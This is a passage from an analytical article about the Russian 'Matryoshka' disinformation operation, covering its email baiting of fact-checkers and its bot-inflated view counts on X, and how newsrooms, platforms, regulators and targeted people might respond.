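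DiResta takes foreign operations seriously, but she also warns against confusing activity with results: "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Most tweets from the Chinese and Iranian networks of 2022 got no likes, though the most successful one had 31,303 engagements. She still thinks platforms should remove failed networks before they build an audience. She worries that people will use a foreign operation as an excuse to dismiss Americans who really hold the views it promotes, as she says some on the left did with "Russian bots" after 2016. Many Americans distrust the Democratic Party for reasons unrelated to Matryoshka.

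Maitland and Sadeghi make the best case for taking small audiences seriously. They argue that if 99 fakes fail and one "lands in the right feed", that one justifies the campaign. The USAID hoax shows that this can happen, but their ratio overstates how often it does. Suppose Matryoshka makes five fakes a day, or about 1,800 a year, and one gets 13 million views while the others get 4,000 each. The fakes would average about 11,000 views, and the single hit would account for nearly two thirds of the total. That is still a cheap way to reach people. A researcher who studied 50 ordinary posts could correctly find tiny audiences yet underestimate the operation's reach.

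Repetition could also make small audiences matter more. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* that people who had seen a false headline once were more likely to rate it as accurate when they saw it again. A voter who has seen four different clips linking Democrats to child abuse might find the fifth more believable. But this effect requires the same people to see several clips, and there is no sign that many did. A few thousand views per post may come from thousands of people who each saw one clip and forgot it.

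News coverage can bring the claims to far more people than the posts did. For example, a fake with 4,000 real views could be the subject of an article with 100,000 readers. Most of those readers also learn that the video is false, so the main risk is that they start to distrust real videos too. Nobody seems to have measured whether coverage of the Matryoshka clips had that effect.

The videos can also hurt people without changing any votes. The fake newscast named a former intern as one of Sherrod Brown's accusers. She told the Associated Press that the allegation was "completely made up" and that it damaged her reputation as well as the senator's. Even a few hundred views could do her serious harm if the viewers include an employer or people in her home town.

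## Deciding what to publish and how to respond

An article about a Matryoshka clip can easily have more readers than the clip had real viewers, so a newsroom that covers the clip may give it the large audience that the bots faked. But if every newsroom ignores the clip, voters who search for the claim may find nothing reliable. Matryoshka's operators have tried to influence this choice since 2023 by asking journalists to check the operation's own fakes.

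### Emails and tags to fact-checkers

For its June 2024 report on the operation, CheckFirst collected 221 emails that 20 organisations had received since August 2023. The senders posed as concerned citizens and mostly used Gmail addresses, often made up of a first name, a surname and a number. Under subject lines such as "Please check", they summarised a rumour and listed links to Telegram, X or pro-Russian websites. The emails arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped on the main Western bank holidays, a schedule more typical of office staff than of concerned citizens. On X, the operators tagged more than 800 organisations in nearly 2,400 posts, according to CheckFirst's summary of the report.

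The operators first posted a fake on Russian-language Telegram channels, then on pro-Kremlin websites and X, and finally emailed links to journalists. A journalist who followed the links would find the story in several places and might conclude that it was spreading by itself. In 2026, inflated view counts could give the same impression with a single post.

In February 2024, a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails with comments on the claims. The sender said they trusted CORRECTIV's judgment and asked whether the outlet could bring its work to the widest possible audience. CheckFirst takes this as proof that the operators wanted coverage even if it debunked their story. A sincere reader could have asked the same thing, but probably wouldn't have sent identical emails to newsrooms across Europe.

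*Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster, 2024) describes a list of 245 email addresses that the operators had used. It included addresses at Bloomberg, the New York Times, the BBC, the Austrian agency APA and Lead Stories, so several of the organisations that dealt with the 2026 fakes had been on the list two years earlier. CheckFirst estimated that the operators sent 71,000 emails between January and September 2024, by multiplying the number of emails it had received itself by the number of addresses. That is about 290 emails per address, but the true total could be much lower, since some addresses may not have received every message.

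CheckFirst's third report, from 2025, adds more than 700 emails and nearly 600 fakes since September 2024. Digital Watch's *AI fake news surge tests EU Digital Services Act* puts the average at 2.6 fakes a day. If each took four hours to check, debunking them all would be more than a full-time job for one person. At ten a day, the top of Antibot4Navalny's estimate for early 2026, the work would take five people.

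Fact-checkers learned to ignore the emails. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, Jordi Ilić of the Croatian site Faktograf recalls that the first few looked like legitimate inquiries, until suspicious attachments and Telegram links appeared. European fact-checkers then warned one another and sent examples to CheckFirst. Exposing the method probably saved them more time than debunking any single fake would have.

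Ignored emails still carry some risk. Vesna Radojević of the Serbian site Raskrikavanje worries that after months of harmless messages, someone will click on a link that installs spyware. The QR codes in some of the fakes pose a similar risk, because whoever controls them can change where they lead at any time. It makes sense to save suspicious material without opening its links on an ordinary work computer. Saving it can also help investigators. Atanasova and colleagues traced the operation's QR codes to someone connected to Otri, a Russian marketing agency.

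### Silence or early warning

One argument for silence is that repeated coverage of a fake adds little evidence but introduces the claim to new readers. CheckFirst found 250 articles about a sample of roughly 50 early fakes, an average of five each, and some fakes had dozens. CheckFirst also warns of "credibility baiting", in which the operators seize on a cautious verdict such as "partially true" to make a campaign look credible. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*, a study by the think tank ISD of about 300 accounts active in the second quarter of 2025, suggests in its title that the operation achieved little. A fact-check has little to correct if hardly anyone saw the fake.

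The case for warning people is that nobody knows in advance which fake will spread widely. The USAID hoax looked like Matryoshka's other work until Elon Musk shared it. A fact-check may not stop someone with 200 million followers from sharing a fake, but it can help his followers, provided they can find it. Few fact-checks of the Talarico videos were available, so chatbots were still repeating the accusation almost a day later.

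These arguments mostly support different kinds of article. The risk of amplification is greatest when a newsroom covers clips one at a time, while a warning works best when it describes the method. CheckFirst urges journalists to be wary of reporting on isolated fakes and to explain the wider campaign whenever they do. The Insider did roughly this in September, presenting 16 videos as one campaign and describing the formula most of them followed. Readers who know that formula can recognise new videos that follow it without a separate article about each one.

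A newsroom could therefore report on the campaign early and check an individual clip only for a specific reason, such as a repost by an account with a large real following, a serious accusation against a named person, or questions from readers. A high view count alone shouldn't be enough, because anyone could then decide what the newsroom covers by spending €13 on views.

An outlet can also make a fact-check available to search engines without promoting it in a push notification or on the front page. People who have seen the claim can then look it up, and fewer people hear the claim for the first time from the fact-check. If another outlet has already published a sound fact-check, linking to it is usually better than writing a new one.

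Accurately reporting that an audience was small can also backfire. MS NOW told its readers that the most popular posts had only dozens of interactions, and Greenfield used that figure to mock the whole story. MS NOW was still right to include it, because leaving it out would have exaggerated the threat and given critics a stronger complaint once they found the number.

### Links and archived copies

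The Insider withheld its links to the September posts, while Lead Stories linked to the posts it checked and archived them. Both choices are defensible, but they suit different claims. A fact-check of a single video is much more convincing if readers can compare the video with the original footage. A newsroom can leave links out of a report that a campaign exists, but readers then have to trust its attribution.

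| Choice | What others can check | What the operation gains |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the posts without links, as The Insider did | Very little | Publicity from the article |
| Link to an archived copy | The text, the date and the counts when someone saved them | Some extra viewers, but no views on X |
| Link to the live post | The account and current counts, until X removes them | Real views, and perhaps likes and reposts |
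| Give archived material to people who ask, as CheckFirst does | Everything saved, but only for those who ask | Almost nothing |

For most articles about Matryoshka, linking to an archived copy seems best. A live link sends real viewers to a post that had almost none, and it stops working when X removes the post. Offering the material on request would have suited The Insider's report particularly well, because other researchers could then have tested the claim that the accounts belonged to the network.

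Embedding the post is a poor choice because it shows the fake to the outlet's readers, even though X doesn't count embedded views. A still image with "FAKE" written across the celebrity's face is safer than one with a warning in the caption, because cropping the picture removes the warning.

### How to word a false view count

"A Russian deepfake of a Hollywood star has reached 200,000 American voters" would be a poor sentence. The figure counts views rather than people, bots had inflated it, and the viewers may not all have been American voters.

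A better version would be: "X showed 200,000 views on the fake video after an hour, but the count then stopped rising and the post had almost no likes, so bots probably supplied most of the views." This makes clear where the number came from and why readers should doubt it. "Probably" and "most" allow for some real viewers.

Many articles don't need the view count, and a headline rarely has room to explain it. Meduza handled this well in its text by giving the range of view counts and calling them "artificially inflated" in the same sentence. Its headline was less careful, describing the deepfake celebrities and then adding that US intelligence says Russia is behind "it", although neither lawmaker whose account of the classified report the article relied on is known to have mentioned those clips.

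Bloomberg's opening sentence, which Political Wire quotes, describes "an army of bots". The phrase suggests a large number of accounts, but nobody outside X can measure how many there were, since a few accounts may have loaded the posts many times.

### Fakes about the people who expose the operation

Matryoshka also makes fakes about its critics. Shalev reports that clips show Brandy Zadrozny of MS NOW, who had exposed the celebrity campaign, appearing to retract her reporting. Graphika also found fakes that attribute invented remarks to Zadrozny, but Shalev's newsletter seems to be the only source that describes a retraction. Readers can check such a claim by looking at the original article, where a news organisation normally says if it has withdrawn the story. If the article is still there without a notice, the retraction is probably false.

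In April 2026, US senators Jeanne Shaheen and Thom Tillis urged Meta and Google to do more against Russian interference in Armenia's elections. The Insider's *Kremlin bot network Matryoshka answers U.S. senators' appeal to Meta and Google* describes the fakes that followed. One used an invented quotation in which John Micklethwait, the editor-in-chief of Bloomberg News, accused the senators of "hypocrisy". Another claimed that VIGINUM had found no Russian disinformation in five years and was suing the Senate committee in an international court.

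The Micklethwait fake appeared about six months before Bloomberg's story on view counts, so it can't have been revenge for that story. The operators may have wanted a name that readers trust. Revenge is more plausible in VIGINUM's case, since the agency had published a detailed account of the network in 2024. By that September, inauthentic accounts were spreading QR codes with VIGINUM's branding. Atanasova and colleagues found that the codes led through a page full of advertisements to the agency's real website, but they couldn't explain why.

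When a newsroom targeted by these fakes publicly denies one, it tells more people about the forgery, just as any other newsroom's coverage would. But a reporter's credibility affects whether people believe her next story, so a short, dated denial on the outlet's own site is probably worth the extra attention it draws to the fake.

### What X can do

X's rules already cover most of what Matryoshka does. They forbid buying or selling engagement and using multiple accounts or automation to make content look more popular. They also restrict fabricated or deceptively altered media that is likely to cause serious harm or widespread confusion on public issues. The first two bans are easier to apply here. Someone could argue that a clip with 4,000 real viewers hasn't caused widespread confusion, but using a hijacked account and bot-supplied views breaks the rules whatever the video shows.

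X has suspended the accounts behind the September videos that Graphika examined. It has also suspended the accounts that first posted Storm-1516's Talarico and Brown videos, according to MPR News. X doesn't seem to have explained the view counts on Matryoshka's posts or said whether it corrected any. CheckFirst found in 2025 that Bluesky acted against most of the operation's accounts while X continued to "underperform".

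X can expose influence networks when it wants to. In 2026 it announced that it had removed a Chinese one, which DiResta calls X's first public takedown in years. But by early 2024 X had largely withdrawn from the system platforms used to warn each other about such networks, according to a Washington Post report she cites. Her former team at Stanford found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China. Rejoining that system would probably help X find some of Matryoshka's accounts sooner.

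Removing a post also removes its view count, so corrections matter mainly for posts that stay up. There are three obvious ways to make them:

- **Discard false views before displaying them.** This would prevent the illusion altogether, but the Matryoshka counts rose within an hour, so X would have to decide very quickly. It might then suppress a real surge of interest in breaking news.
- **Subtract them later.** Once X had identified the accounts behind the views, it could lower a count from 200,000 to perhaps 4,000. Screenshots of the old number would survive, so the post would need a visible note about the change. The operators could also estimate how many of their bots X had detected by watching the count fall. Correcting many posts at once, a day or two later, would make this harder.
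- **Hide the count while X investigates.** This is quick and doesn't require an exact figure. But it would also hide the plateau that outside researchers use to detect inflation, unless X still gave them the readings.

X shouldn't present any of these as a punishment, or Matryoshka could embarrass an honest candidate by buying false views for her posts.

Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write, can help readers recognize a fake video. A note on the video can appear on other posts that contain it, which is useful when several accounts share the same clip. Notes are not much help with the view count, because their writers can't see who supplied the views any better than other outsiders can.

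### Who warned American voters

The US government had fewer people working on foreign influence operations in 2026 than in 2024. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center, the State Department's unit against foreign propaganda. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated intelligence on such operations.

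The administration says this kind of work led to censorship. DiResta disputes this with figures from the 2020 election, when the Global Engagement Center sent 15 relevant tips to a research project she helped run. Thirteen mentioned foreign state media. Her team considered nine worth passing to a platform, and none of the 15 contained a request to remove anything. She is defending her own work, but the documents are public, so critics can check her count. She notes that a State Department contractor has since advertised for researchers who can map bot networks, which suggests the department still wants some of the work done.

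In 2024, the FBI publicly warned about two fake election videos that misused its name. CISA also identified some videos as Russian disinformation in past elections, but it didn't respond when the Associated Press asked about the Talarico and Brown videos, according to MPR News. No agency seems to have issued a similar on-the-record warning about Matryoshka's celebrity clips. The public warnings came from Antibot4Navalny, journalists and Graphika, and later from Senator Warner and Representative Himes, who described a classified report.

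The lawmakers' remarks are a poor substitute for an agency's statement. An agency could have named particular clips and said how confident it was in the attribution, as US agencies did in 2024. Voters might have distrusted that too, but they would have had specific claims to check.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce serious risks to elections and public debate. They must consider how fake accounts and automation could manipulate their services, and the law lists clear labels for deepfakes among the possible remedies. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The law doesn't specifically require accurate view counts, but the Commission could reasonably ask X how it handles counts that bots can inflate cheaply.

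The law covers risks within the EU, so the American clips are a weak basis for a case. Matryoshka's fakes about French, German and Spanish politics are a much better one.

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its risk management and content moderation. Alliance4Europe's *X-ploitation* argues that X's handling of Doppelgänger and Matryoshka is further evidence of a systemic problem. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for its treatment of researchers, its advertising records and the misleading design of its blue checkmarks. But it was still investigating X's measures against manipulation, and it doesn't seem to have published a decision on them since.

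Outsiders also have trouble telling whether platforms' measures work. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) points out that the EU's latest annual report on these risks names no measure as good practice, for the second year running, and that information about platforms' efforts still comes from the platforms themselves. Science Feedback requested random samples of posts under the Act to measure misinformation for its *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), but only LinkedIn supplied one.

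### Remedies for celebrities and candidates

A celebrity whose face appears in a clip can report it to X for impersonation or manipulated media. CheckFirst encourages people and organisations to use these formal channels. In the EU, X must explain its decision and offer a way to appeal. A report is most useful if it lists every known copy, since removing one post leaves the others up.

A copyright notice may get a fake video removed faster than a complaint that the video is false. The New York Times presumably owns its interview with Taylor Swift, so it could send X a takedown notice for the clip with false captions. A platform that ignores valid notices risks losing its legal protection against copyright claims. Swift might not be able to send such a notice, because appearing in an interview doesn't make her its owner.

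Lawsuits look much less promising. Many American states restrict the unauthorised use of a person's name or likeness, and some protect the voice, but these laws often apply to commercial uses such as advertising. The makers of the clips are anonymous and probably in Russia, and federal law generally protects X from liability for what its users post. In August 2025, in a case X had joined, a federal judge struck down a California law that would have made large platforms block deceptive election deepfakes.

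In 2019, Texas made it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate. The Talarico videos appeared 14 days before the vote, so their makers may well have broken that law, but Texas has little chance of arresting them. The large accounts that spread one of the videos probably didn't break the law unless they also helped make the video.

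For a candidate, the more urgent decision is whether to respond publicly. If a Matryoshka clip has a few thousand real viewers, it's probably enough to prepare a short denial for reporters who ask. The Talarico video had spread much too far for that. MPR News reports that his spokesperson blamed "the most powerful people in the world" for attacking him with deepfakes and foreign bots. That may have worked as a campaign message, but it made it less clear who had made the video. The former pupil's statement that he wasn't the man in it was much better evidence.

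Private people named in these videos have no press office to answer for them. A newsroom should ask them whether they want to be named before it repeats their names, because the correction may become the first result when an employer searches for them. Haya Akbik, the former intern named in the Brown video, chose to speak publicly and called on Congress to regulate "AI slop on the internet".
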